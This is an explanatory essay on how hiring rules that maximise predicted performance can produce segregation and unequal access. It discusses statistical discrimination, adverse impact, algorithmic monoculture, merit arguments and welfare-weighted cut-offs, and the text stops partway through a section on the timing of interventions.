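# The social costs of hiring rules that look optimal: segregation, inequality and unequal access

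## What a hiring rule optimises and what it leaves out

Employers hire under uncertainty, using information such as a CV, a test result or an interview to judge how well a candidate would do in the job. A selection rule is a procedure that turns such information into a decision about who gets a job or another scarce good, such as a loan or a university place. The rule may be a manager's habit or a piece of software. Many selection rules use a success prediction, an estimate of how well a candidate would do on one chosen measure, such as sales, tenure (how long the person stays) or a manager's rating. The rule then accepts candidates who score above a set level, called the cut-off.

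Employers turn to software because they receive so many applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, and the figure can be far higher for large firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies 156 employers that screened applicants through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database, so applicants scored well if they played the way current staff did. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Anyone below 0.5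 was labelled "do not recommend", which usually meant rejection without human review. About 42% of applications ended at this stage.

A rule of this kind may serve the employer well without serving everyone else. Discussing its effects on others requires a few terms.

### Terms for the effects on groups and markets

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. Many such decisions together can produce segregation, the concentration of different social groups in different jobs, firms, neighbourhoods or networks. Fabris and colleagues distinguish horizontal segregation, across industries, from vertical segregation, in which some groups seldom reach senior posts. Both can carry over into new hiring, because recruiters treat past experience as a main sign of suitability.

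Statistical discrimination means treating individuals differently because their group is believed to differ on average, without any dislike of the group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out the standard model, which goes back to the economist Edmund Phelps. A worker has skill q, and the employer sees only a noisy signal of it, θ. If skill in the worker's group has mean μ and variance σ², and the noise has variance s², the employer's best estimate is

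E[q | θ] = (σ² / (σ² + s²)) · θ + (s² / (σ² + s²)) · μ

The employer's estimate of an applicant's skill is a weighted average of the applicant's own signal and the group's mean, with more weight on the group's mean when the signal is noisier. For example, two applicants both score 1 on a test, but their groups have mean skills of 0 and −0.5. If the noise variance equals the skill variance, the employer estimates their skill at 0.5 and 0.25. The first applicant therefore has better prospects despite the identical scores, even if the employer dislikes neither group.

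Adverse impact, by contrast, is a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intention behind the rule. The usual test is the American four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The EEOC's text (2024) allows exceptions both ways: a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. By October 2026 the agency had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines containing the rule to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, though the National Law Review notes that other agencies could continue to apply them.

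Whether a hiring rule shows adverse impact can depend on whether positions are pooled or tested separately. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the test for adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as the guidelines do, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions.

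Monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same or very similar selection rules. It is a matter of degree. Employers who share a vendor may still use different models. Most clients of the vendor pymetrics did, but 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company.

### The narrow optimum

Let Y be a candidate's success on the chosen measure, in units that the employer can set against costs. Let x be what the employer knows about the candidate, and c the cost of hiring. The employer's best rule is to hire when

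E[Y | X = x] ≥ c

that is, when the expected value of success, given what the employer knows, is at least the cost. The proof is short. Rejecting a candidate yields zero, and hiring one yields E[Y | X = x] − c on average. Any other rule that uses the same information must at some point either accept a candidate whose expected value falls short of the cost, or turn away one whose expected value exceeds it. Neither can help the employer.

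When places are limited, hiring one person means turning away the next-best candidate, so the effective cut-off rises with the number and quality of applicants. Zhu and Ryzhov (2022) model the extreme case of a single vacancy in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*. The employer uses data on past workers to estimate how each attribute relates to performance, predicts the performance of each of K applicants, and hires the one with the highest prediction.

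The case for a single cut-off does not rest only on the employer's profit. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that if the costs and benefits of a decision are roughly equal for everyone, the cut-off that maximises total welfare also maximises the welfare of each community. It also lists conditions that weaken this argument. Errors may do more harm to one group than another, which is one reason for group-specific cut-offs. The decision-maker may dislike risk. Decisions may also have large externalities, so that the value of accepting one person depends on what happens to others. That last condition is hard to dismiss in hiring, because the formula has no term for at least four sets of people.

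When an employer calculates the value of a hiring rule, a rejection counts as zero, but the rejected applicant may lose wages and spend longer out of work. The harm depends largely on whether the next employer judges the applicant differently, which the first employer has no reason to find out.

A firm's hiring rule also affects other employers, because a candidate it hires is no longer available to them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire in turn from one pool, where the second firm may do better or worse depending on how the first one chose.

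A hiring rule also leaves out its effect on people who have yet to enter the market. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers decide how much to train before they apply. Training pays only to the extent that employers can see its results. If the noise in a group's signal is as large as the variation in its members' underlying ability, those workers invest half as much in training as they would if employers could observe skill perfectly. A firm that tolerates a poor test for one group therefore gives that group's next generation less reason to train, and no single firm bears the resulting loss.

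The last set of people is the rejected person's friends, relatives and neighbours. Fabris and colleagues report that social ties shape who hears of an opening and who gets a referral. If so, when someone is out of work, everyone they know has one fewer employed contact. Where groups keep mostly to their own networks, that loss stays within the group.

One could add the expected effect on outsiders to E[Y | X = x] and hire when the sum is at least c. This rule is hard to use because the effect can be positive or negative, depends on what other employers are doing, and cannot be determined from the application form.

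### Why few places magnify a small gap

The narrow rule can turn modest group differences into large ones, even when it ignores group membership. Suppose that two equally large groups, A and B, apply for the same jobs. Each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the average is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The groups overlap heavily, with about 31% of group B scoring above group A's average. The employer applies the same cut-off to everybody.

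| Cut-off | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio of B to A | Group B's share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 | 30% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 21% |

The candidates are the same in every row. At a cut-off of −1.0, the rule satisfies the four-fifths guideline. At 1.0, it selects 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B, a ratio of 0.42, and at 2.0 the ratio is 0.27. Positions in the pymetrics data had an average of 2,404 applicants. Selecting only one applicant in 2,404 would require a cut-off near 3.2 and give a ratio of about 0.16.

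This happens because the bell curve falls away proportionally faster the further one goes from its centre. Any high cut-off is half a point further from group B's centre than from group A's, and that gap reduces group B's numbers relative to group A's more in the tail than near the middle. At a score of exactly s, there are e^(−0.5s − 0.125) members of group B for each member of group A, which is 0.88 at a score of 0, 0.54 at a score of 1 and 0.32 at a score of 2. An employer with few places recruits only from the tail, while one with many places also recruits from the middle, where the groups are more evenly mixed.

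Hiring the top scorer can put a group at a disadvantage even when its average score is the same as everyone else's. Zhu and Ryzhov prove that when one opening goes to the best of K applicants, the winner's likely group depends, as K grows, only on the make-up of the extreme top of the distribution. If two groups have normal scores with the same mean but one has a slightly smaller spread, that group's chance of supplying the winner tends to zero, however small the difference and however many of its members apply. Real applicant pools are finite, but the group with the smaller spread is at a disadvantage well before the limit.

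Poor information alone can cause such a difference in spread. Suppose both groups have the same distribution of skill, with variance 1, but the employer's signal has a noise variance of 0.25 for group A and 1 for group B. Phelps's formula then gives estimates for group B that bunch more tightly around the average, because the signal for that group is noisier. At a cut-off of 0.5 on estimated skill, group B's selection rate is 83% of group A's, and at 1.5 it is 36%. Fang and Moro report a general version of this result by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch, in which the probability that the better-understood group fills every place approaches one as the number of candidates per place grows, even though the two groups are equally able.

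### Three faults that look alike in the figures

A selection ratio of 0.42 is not enough to determine why the scores differ. Critics of hiring software often treat three complaints as one, though they need quite different fixes.

The prediction may be wrong for a group, and supervisors' ratings are a common source of the error. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes about competence can lower the ratings of women and Black employees, and that minority staff can lose out where good personal relations with a manager lift an evaluation. A model trained on those ratings may forecast them very accurately and still underestimate how well such candidates would work, which gives the employer the wrong value for E[Y | X = x]. Better data would then help both the employer and the applicants, since the firm is turning away good workers. The error is harder to find than to correct, because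 the firm never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and, if the ratings are biased, has no reliable measure of performance even for those it hired.

Alternatively, the prediction may be accurate but the goal too narrow. Suppose a firm predicts tenure, and people with long commutes do leave sooner. Where past discrimination has shaped who lives near the workplace and who has reliable transport, an accurate forecast will mark down some groups more than others. More data will only make the forecast firmer. Y, the outcome being predicted, needs to change, because even the employer presumably wants more from its staff than that they stay. The pymetrics models may have the same fault, since a person might do a job well in a way that no current employee does. But Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether gameplay predicts performance, so we cannot tell from their figures which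 of these two faults, if either, lies behind the adverse impact they found.

Third, a rule may do harm because everyone uses it, even when its predictions are accurate and its goal is well chosen. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen with two firms, each of which uses either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people in total if both used their evaluators. This is because the second firm to hire would otherwise take the runner-up from a ranking with the same mistakes the first firm relied on, whereas its own evaluator would judge the remaining candidates afresh. Better data about a group or a broader measure of success would not solve this, because neither firm gains by switching alone. The theorem shows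 that such a loss is possible, not how often it occurs, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would outweigh the effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by the quality of the firms' hires, so the loss they identify falls on employers.

Harm to applicants needs a separate argument, because a shared hiring rule doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number go without work whether or not firms share a rule, though a shared rule does change who they are. The impression that it leaves more people out comes from assuming that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. Under that assumption, a variety of rules does leave fewer people out, but only because firms then hire more people in total.

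## The case for hiring on the best prediction

Defenders of hiring on the best prediction think a job should go to the person who would do it best, for society's sake as well as the employer's. Some care most about total output and some about what applicants deserve. Others want to limit bias, or think governments have better ways to reduce inequality. A person can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest.

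### Better matches and total output

The psychologists Hunter and Schmidt trace the idea that productivity depends on how well people's capacities fit their jobs back to Plato's *Republic*. If a gifted surgeon is stacking shelves, patients lose as well as the surgeon. In *Meritocracy across Countries*, Bandiera, Kotia and colleagues (2024) compared 28 countries and found that workers' skills match their jobs more closely where national income is higher, though the correlation cannot show which causes which.

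The economist Gary Becker worked out in 1973 when it pays to put the best people in the best positions. Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, restates the result for students and colleges, and the same algebra covers workers and jobs. Take two workers with skills e_H and e_L, the first higher, and two jobs of quality c_H and c_L. Let f(e, c) be what a worker of skill e produces in a job of quality c. Putting the stronger worker in the better job yields at least as much in total when

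f(e_H, c_H) − f(e_H, c_L) ≥ f(e_L, c_H) − f(e_L, c_L)

Giving the stronger worker the better job maximizes total output only if that job adds at least as much to the stronger worker's output as to the weaker worker's. Where it adds more, economists call skill and job quality complements. Suppose the workers' skills are 3 and 1, the job qualities are 2 and 1, and each worker's output is skill multiplied by quality. Total output is 6 + 1 = 7 if the stronger worker gets the better job and 3 + 2 = 5 if the weaker worker does. If output is instead the square root of the sum of skill and quality, the totals are 3.65 and 3.73, so the weaker worker should have the better job.

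The argument that hiring on the best prediction raises output is strong for jobs where a small difference in skill matters a great deal, as it may in surgery. It is weaker where people who start behind gain the most from a good workplace. Which case holds is an empirical question, and Durlauf reports little evidence either way for colleges.

Finding the best person for one job also differs from finding the best assignment of people to all jobs. Daniels (1996), in *Merit and meritocracy*, asks in what sense being able to do a job better than others gives somebody a claim to it. He considers a whole society that assigns jobs by merit and argues that claims to jobs rest on the productivity of the entire assignment. The small example below illustrates this, using figures for the value each person would produce in each job.

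| | As analyst | As trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

A firm looking for an analyst would hire Ann, which leaves Ben to work as a trainer and gives a total of 13. With Ben as analyst and Ann as trainer, the total is 17. On Daniels's view, Ben has the better claim to the analyst's job, even though Ann would do it better. The firm cannot learn this from its applicants' scores, because Ben's claim depends on how well Ann would do in another job.

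A defender of the single firm's rule can reply that wages solve the problem. The firm that needs a trainer gains 6 by hiring Ann instead of Ben, while the other firm gains 2, so the first can outbid the second. But this requires pay that can adjust, which fixed pay scales prevent. Each firm must also keep the value its workers create, so wages don't solve the problem when some of the benefit or harm falls outside both firms. So even someone who defends the rule purely on productivity has to consider more than one employer's ranking.

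### What the best applicant can claim

Other defenders appeal to what applicants are owed. Mulligan, in *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, gives two common reasons for hiring the best qualified candidate. The owner will generally make the most money that way, and passing over the best candidate does that person an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) collects several accounts of the injustice. David Miller thinks people should earn in proportion to what they contribute, so a better candidate who is passed over loses the chance to earn a fitting reward. George Sher argues that hiring by merit respects all applicants, including the unsuccessful ones, by treating them as "agents whose purposeful acts can make a difference in the world".

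Jahel Queralt told the Stone Center (2026) that the principle was central to the French Revolution and to feminist and civil rights struggles. Queralt defends a version of meritocracy that does not treat market success as a sign of moral worth. Orchestras apply the principle literally when they audition players behind a screen.

Nobody can observe future performance, so every judgement of an applicant's qualifications is a forecast from past or present facts. *Predicting Performance* (Sher, 1987) asks whether some ways of forecasting are improper even when they are more accurate than any alternative. Sher holds that what applicants deserve depends on their potential future performance, of which a test score is only evidence. He also accepts that a method is worse if it adds to a pattern of employment that psychologically damages a group. He suspects that the harm depends on how visible and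 prestigious the jobs are and how shameful it is to lack the abilities they require, so he doubts that strength tests for firefighters do much harm. This is a large concession from a philosopher who believes the best qualified deserve the job, because it takes into account a selection rule's effects on people who never applied.

Desert and prediction can favor different applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hypothetical applicants to a widget factory, Daryl and John. Daryl is faster, more careful and more collegial, but the factory is full of racists who dislike his race, so he would produce fewer widgets than John. An employer relying on an accurate forecast of output would hire John, while anyone who believes in desert must say the job belongs to Daryl. In a case like this, desert is an argument against hiring on the best prediction.

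A different problem is that predictions of job performance are weak. In *What's Fair*, an older Boston Review essay, Cappelli puts the correlation between even the best selection tests and performance below 0.5. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 means that the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker two times in three. When their scores are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart, that falls to about 52%. That small edge still gives the employer a reason to choose the higher scorer, but it is hard to see how it gives the applicant a right to the job. In *Justice in Hiring*, Carey (2024) argues that justice often requires a lottery among sufficiently qualified candidates, because each has an equal moral claim to meaningful work. Among close scorers, such a lottery would lower the expected performance of the person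 hired very little.

Thomas Mulligan told The Inequality Podcast (2026) that most serious defenders of merit require equal opportunity as well as selection by merit. If some runners have a head start, the first across the line has no moral claim to the medal. *The Limits of Meritocracy in a Racially Divided Society* (2026) calls meritocracy "thin" when it considers fairness only at the point of selection. The equal-opportunity condition greatly limits the argument from desert, since the top scorer in a country with very unequal schools may not deserve the job in the sense these defenders intend. It doesn't affect the argument from output, because skill is useful however a person acquired it.

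### Merit for what?

The economist Amartya Sen had a more basic objection, quoted by Durlauf, that meritocracy is "essentially underdefined" until someone specifies the objectives by which to judge merit. Durlauf accepts this and responds by defining a person's merit as the contribution that person would make to stated social aims. He imagines three planners, each assigning a stronger and a weaker student to a better and a worse college. The first wants to produce the most outstanding graduate possible, and gives the stronger student the better college. The second cares most about the weaker student, and gives that student the better college. The third wants the highest total skill, and cannot decide without knowing whether student skill and college quality are complements. Each assignment is efficient for the planner's own aim, so Durlauf rejects a general trade-off between equality and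 efficiency.

People who think jobs should go to those who deserve them can answer that the job itself determines what counts as merit. Aristotle thought the best flute should go to the best flute player, whatever the player's birth. That is convincing for flutes and much skilled work, but less convincing for medicine or teaching, because people disagree about what those jobs are for. Ronald Dworkin once wrote that if a black skin enabled a doctor to do a particular medical job better, it was "merit" as well. He later withdrew the word "merit", comparing race to a basketball player's height, which is not a merit but may still help the team. He still held that such a person might contribute more. Whether or not such traits are called merit, an employer's chosen measure of success does not settle who should have the job.

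Sen's objection limits the case for hiring on the best prediction but doesn't defeat it. A firm can still hire on predicted sales, as long as it explains why sales are the right aim instead of just calling the scores merit.

Even when everyone agrees on the aim, choosing selection rules can be difficult because people are selected several times in their lives. Durlauf shows that rules that are each efficient at their own stage can be inefficient together. Suppose that placing the strongest pupils in the best schools leaves two pupils with skills of 9 and 1, while mixing them leaves 5 and 4. Sorting produces more total skill, 10 rather than 9. But if each person's eventual output is the square root of their skill, sorting yields an output of 3 + 1 = 4, while mixing yields about 4.24. Later selection cannot make up for the gap in skill that early sorting created. The same could happen with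 first jobs wherever people learn much of what they know at work.

Defenders of simple rules can argue that it is safer to pick the best qualified at each stage. To find the best sequence of assignments, a planner would need to know how schools and firms turn skill into output, and Durlauf concedes that social scientists know little about this. Durlauf considers that conclusion too harsh, since economists have methods for making decisions with poor information. But anyone who proposes a more complicated hiring rule should be able to say what information it needs and who has it.

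### A rule that others can inspect

Employers without a formal hiring rule usually rely on private judgement. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that private judgement leaves the most room for bias and is very hard to examine. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why one candidate seemed better than another, or may not know. With software, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and see whether the decision changes.

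Algorithmic hiring involves two programs, a "trainer" that uses past data to build a "screener", which then scores applicants. People choose which outcome the trainer predicts, which facts about candidates it uses and which past cases it learns from. If the company has kept the records, a court can examine each choice and work out how much of a gap in hiring rates between groups it explains. Any remaining gap may reflect disadvantages that arose before anyone applied, such as worse schools.

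Inspection can also show when ignoring race does harm. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils than the pupils' abilities warrant. A program can correct for this bias only if it has data on race, which lets it detect that these pupils later earn better college grades than their letters suggested.

Accuracy may bring gains of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pretrial jailing in New York, where a better ranking of defendants by risk could in principle cut the number jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. African-American and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would benefit most. Hiring differs because an employer with ten vacancies still fills ten, however good the ranking, whereas a city can jail fewer people.

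All this depends on access to the records. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the law must require companies to store training data and make it available, and that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. An essay at Econlib adds that software moves discretion into the design of the model, where outsiders find it harder to see and contest. Its example is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon later abandoned. The tool learned from the CVs of mostly male past hires and marked down those that seemed to come from women. It worked as designed, in that it predicted well on its data and scored everyone by the same procedure.

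The Amazon case supports both sides. The fault lay in the data and the goal, as critics of such software would expect, but people could find it because there was a model to test. The argument for inspection still holds, provided somebody outside the company has the right to inspect. But it doesn't favour predicting success in the narrow sense, because an employer could write a concern for outsiders into its software and apply that rule just as consistently. Kleinberg and colleagues even see it as an advantage that algorithms put numbers on the trade-offs between competing goals, so that people have to choose openly. A test for discrimination may also miss an externality, since a program can treat every applicant properly and still harm people who never applied.

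### Taxes instead of hiring rules

The last argument is that inequality matters, but hiring is the wrong place to deal with it. The best-known version is about legal rules in general. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income*, ask whether courts should favour the poor, for instance by making rich people pay higher damages after accidents. Suppose high earners pay income tax at 30% and such a rule takes another 1% of their income. They lose 31% of each extra dollar, so their incentive to work is the same as under a 31% tax. But the rule also distorts the activity it governs, because the rich take too much care and the poor too little. The government could drop the rule, raise the tax to 31% and have money left over.

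Their proof shows how to do this at every income. Let t(y) be the tax on income y, a(y) the cost of accidents to a person with that income under the redistributive rule, and â the cost under the efficient rule, which is the same for everybody. The government adopts the efficient rule and replaces the old tax with

t(y) + a(y) − â

Each person's tax and accident costs then add up to the same total as before, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, the efficient rule costs everyone $1,000. The redistributive rule costs $500 for people with no income, rising steadily with income to $2,000 for people earning $100,000. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the redistributive rule costs $1,250 on average. Replacing it with the efficient rule leaves the government with an extra $250 per person, which it can hand out to make everyone better off.

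The same reasoning applies to a rule that makes employers hire people with lower predicted output to raise the incomes of the poor. If income is the only concern, the government would do better to let employers hire the most productive applicants, then tax the larger output and give the money to the poor.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies less well to the social costs of hiring. In the accident example, the efficient rule makes people pay for all the harm they cause. A hiring rule that was efficient in the same sense would charge employers for harm to outsiders, which the narrow rule leaves out. The argument applies only once a rule accounts for externalities, so it gives no reason to ignore them.

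The model also leaves out job rejection. People in it differ in ability and choose how hard to work, and their income is ability multiplied by effort, so nobody looks for a job and fails to get one. Kaplow and Shavell say in a note that they are discussing the distribution of income or wealth, not what people deserve. 藤谷 (Fujitani) similarly writes in *法制度の効率性と租税法の役割*, a Japanese review of the debate, that the 1994 article takes no position on whether law should deal with inequalities other than income. According to the review, most critics object to people who present the result as covering more than the model does.

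Some disadvantages are also hard for a tax office to see. In *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor*, a reply to the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) illustrate this problem by comparing blind people with clumsy people. The government can identify blind people and help them directly, but it cannot identify clumsy people, so it might help them by going easier on anyone who causes an accident. A lack of useful contacts is more like clumsiness, since it doesn't appear on a tax return. But Kaplow and Shavell warn that such adjustments can favour the rich as easily as the poor, and that without evidence nobody knows which way to adjust. Similarly, a hiring rule meant to help the badly connected might mostly help the well-off members of a group.

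The argument also depends on politics, because the proof requires the tax to rise when the redistributive rule is removed. If a legislature abolishes the rule and leaves taxes alone, the poor lose. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that courts could redistribute much without the legislature noticing, but they do not try to settle what to do when taxes redistribute too little.

Believers in merit usually prefer better schooling to quotas because it addresses unequal opportunity before anyone applies for a job. But schooling takes years and does little for a 45-year-old looking for work now. Better schools also may not be enough, because members of a group have less reason to acquire skills if employers cannot see those skills clearly, as in Lundberg and Startz's model.

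Critics also object that money cannot replace what a job provides. Sayer, drawing on the philosopher Paul Gomberg, argues that complex work develops a person's abilities and brings recognition and self-esteem, while dull work does the opposite. A cash payment does not provide these benefits, and it does not give a neighbour someone in work to ask about vacancies. The tax argument therefore still holds for low income, but it is not a complete answer to exclusion.

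The objection does not show that employers should hire differently. If the number of good jobs stays the same, giving one to somebody who scored lower takes it from somebody else, who loses the same recognition and contacts. To justify the change, a critic has to show that the job is worth more to the lower scorer, or that the losses do more damage when they fall repeatedly on one group. Gomberg's own complaint is that satisfying work is concentrated in some jobs when it could be shared among all of them. Rivera (2026), in *Stratification by Design*, likewise thinks less biased measures of merit are not enough, and wants less to depend on being selected at all. An employer could adopt either proposal and still give each job to the applicant with the highest predicted performance.

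## The case for building social costs into the decision

A hiring rule can account for its effects on outsiders in the prediction it makes about applicants or in the decision based on that prediction. Much of the computer science on this subject starts with the prediction. Researchers define what would make it fair, then train the most accurate model that meets the definition. Welfare economists would instead use the most accurate prediction available and let society's concern for equality change what the employer does with it.

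### Weighting the prediction

A welfare weight is a number stating how much a benefit to one group counts in a judgement of what is best for society. Write ψ_g for the weight on group g. The adjusted rule is to hire when

ψ_g · E[Y | X = x] ≥ t

where t is the level at which the jobs run out. With equal weights, this is the employer's own rule. If group B's weight is 1.1 and group A's is 1, a group B candidate with a predicted value of 10 ranks level with a group A candidate at 11.

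The rule comes from Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They imagine a planner who fills a fixed number of places and wants to maximize the total success of the people chosen, with each person's success weighted by their group. The planner therefore ranks applicants by expected success times their group's weight and picks from the top. Everyone in a group has the same weight, so the weights don't change the order within a group. They only change how people in one group rank against people in the other, which gives each group its own cut-off for predicted success.

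Planners who disagree about equality should therefore still want the same predictor. A planner who cares a great deal about group B and one who cares only about output both need to know who in group B would do best. Rambachan and colleagues call this equity irrelevance. Neither planner would hide group membership from the algorithm, delete characteristics that differ between groups, or accept a less accurate model because its predictions look more equal. Each of these steps loses information, and the planner can already help group B by moving the cut-offs.

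The result holds even when the data are biased. Rambachan and colleagues use the example of performance reviews, which employers often treat as a measure of productivity. Suppose managers mark group B down by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the algorithm predicts a review of 3.5 for a group B candidate and 3.6 for a group A candidate. A planner who knows about the bias corrects the first prediction to 3.8 and ranks the group B candidate above the group A candidate, even before applying any welfare weight. The planner would discard the reviews only if they contained no information about productivity.

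But the planner can't get the 0.3 from the data, which contain reviews but not true productivity. Collecting more reviews therefore can't settle how unfair the managers are. The theorem takes the planner's belief about this as given, so two planners with the same data and weights will hire different people if one trusts the managers and the other doesn't. Equity irrelevance protects the algorithm from one kind of tampering, but people still have to judge how biased the reviews are, which is the hardest question about biased data.

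Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, reach a similar rule by another route. They search all possible ways of making yes-or-no decisions from a given set of facts for those that give the most fairness between groups for a given benefit to the decision-maker. The best are always group-specific cut-offs on the probability of success, however engineers build the system. For some measures of fairness, though, the best rule has an upper cut-off, so it accepts people with a low probability of success ahead of people with a high one. This can happen when the measure requires equal success rates among those accepted, because picking weaker members of the stronger group is one way to equalize the rates. A planner who starts from welfare weights, as Rambachan and colleagues do, never has a reason to do this.

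### What equal selection rates would cost

The earlier two-group example shows how large a weight might have to be. Scores have a standard deviation of one point in each group, with a mean of 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. Suppose 10,000 people from each group apply. A single cut-off of 1.0 accepts 1,587 from group A and 668 from group B, a total of 2,255, or 11.27% of all applicants.

To fill the same number of jobs at equal rates, the employer takes the top 11.27% of each group. In a normal distribution, that share starts 1.21 standard deviations above the mean, so the cut-offs are 1.21 for group A and −0.5 + 1.21 = 0.71 for group B.

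The average of a standard normal distribution above a point z is φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of people below it. Under the single cut-off, the average score of those hired from group A is 0.2420 / 0.1587 = 1.53. The same cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations above group B's mean, so the average for those hired from group B is −0.5 + 0.1295 / 0.0668 = 1.44. The overall average, weighted by the numbers hired, is 1.50. With separate cut-offs, the averages are 0.1914 / 0.1127 = 1.70 in group A, 1.20 in group B and 1.45 overall.

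The employer loses about 0.05 points per hire. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much society gains each time a job goes to group B instead of group A. The table gives the best cut-offs when the planner adds a fixed bonus to every group B score.

| Bonus for group B | Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | Hired from A | Hired from B | Mean score of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,587 | 668 | 1.50 |
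| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1,364 | 891 | 1.49 |
| 0.37 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1,253 | 1,002 | 1.47 |
| 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 1,127 | 1,127 | 1.45 |

A bonus of 0.37 is enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and equal selection rates require 0.5. The first job to move causes almost no loss in score, since the two candidates are nearly tied. The last goes to someone who scored 0.71 instead of someone who scored 1.21, a loss of half a point. The average loss over all 459 jobs that move is about a quarter of a point. So equal selection rates are better than a single cut-off if moving a job is worth at least a quarter of a point, but they are the best possible split only if it is worth half a point.

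If one point of score is worth $10,000 of output, moving the last job costs $5,000. A government that thought the move was worth that much could pay employers $5,000 for each group B hire. These cut-offs would then be the most profitable for employers filling the same number of jobs.

The same choice can be expressed as a multiplier, but nobody can judge whether a welfare weight is extreme without knowing what it multiplies. At the cut-offs, group B's weight must be 1.21 / 0.71, or about 1.7 times group A's, which seems drastic. But a score of zero here is only group A's average, and even an average worker produces something. If that worker's output is worth 10 points, the multiplier falls to 11.21 / 10.71, or about 1.05.

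### When private employers own the algorithm

Employers, not a social planner, fill most jobs, so Rambachan and colleagues also consider a regulator who can only tell firms which characteristics they may use, not whom to hire. In their model, some employers value the same output less when it comes from group B, while the other employers and the regulator value it equally. The model also assumes that candidates with the same relevant characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group, but that characteristics predicting low productivity are more common in group B.

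Suppose the regulator is deciding whether employers may consider how far an applicant lives from work. One employer wants to use distance because it predicts attendance, and another because it screens out group B. Banning it makes the first employer's predictions less accurate, while allowing it lets the second discriminate. The regulator doesn't know which employers are prejudiced or which characteristics are useful, and has to set one rule for all employers. So even the best rule allows some discrimination if prejudice is strong enough to change how some candidates rank.

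Algorithms can change this if employers disclose enough. In a full audit, the regulator sees the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule. It learns which characteristics predict success at each firm, allows those, and bans all others along with group membership. A prejudiced employer then has to rank candidates as an unprejudiced one would, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. If employers disclose only the decision rule, such as a scoring formula, the outcome is no better than with human hiring, because the regulator can see that a firm counts distance from work but not whether distance predicts success.

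The regulator forbids the use of group membership because a prejudiced employer, unlike the planner, cannot be trusted to use it to help group B. The ban therefore only seems to contradict equity irrelevance, in which the planner gives the algorithm that information.

The zero means only that prejudiced employers hire the same people as unprejudiced employers who have the same prediction. Group B may still get far fewer jobs because its members less often have the characteristics that predict success. The regulator in this model wants no equality beyond what stopping prejudice achieves, so the result does not lead to the planner's separate cut-offs.

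It also assumes that everyone agrees on what success is and that audits are perfectly accurate. Rambachan and colleagues point to a health-care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health. An auditor who accepted cost as the right outcome to predict would have found nothing wrong.

### Helping before or after people acquire skills

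A planner with a target for group B's share of jobs can act when people train or when they apply. In *Valuing Diversity*, Fryer and Loury (2013) combine this choice of timing with a choice between "sighted" policies, which may treat people differently by group, and "blind" policies, which may not.

| | Before people acquire skills | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | Minority scholarships, targeted training | Reserved jobs, separate admission standards |
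| Blind | Subsidies for everyone towards training that helps the group most | Automatic university places for the top 10% of each high school class, partial lotteries |

In their model, each person decides whether to train, and training raises productivity on average but not with certainty. People then bid for a fixed number of productive positions. Training is more costly on average for group B, for reasons such as poorer schools, so its members train less and win fewer positions.

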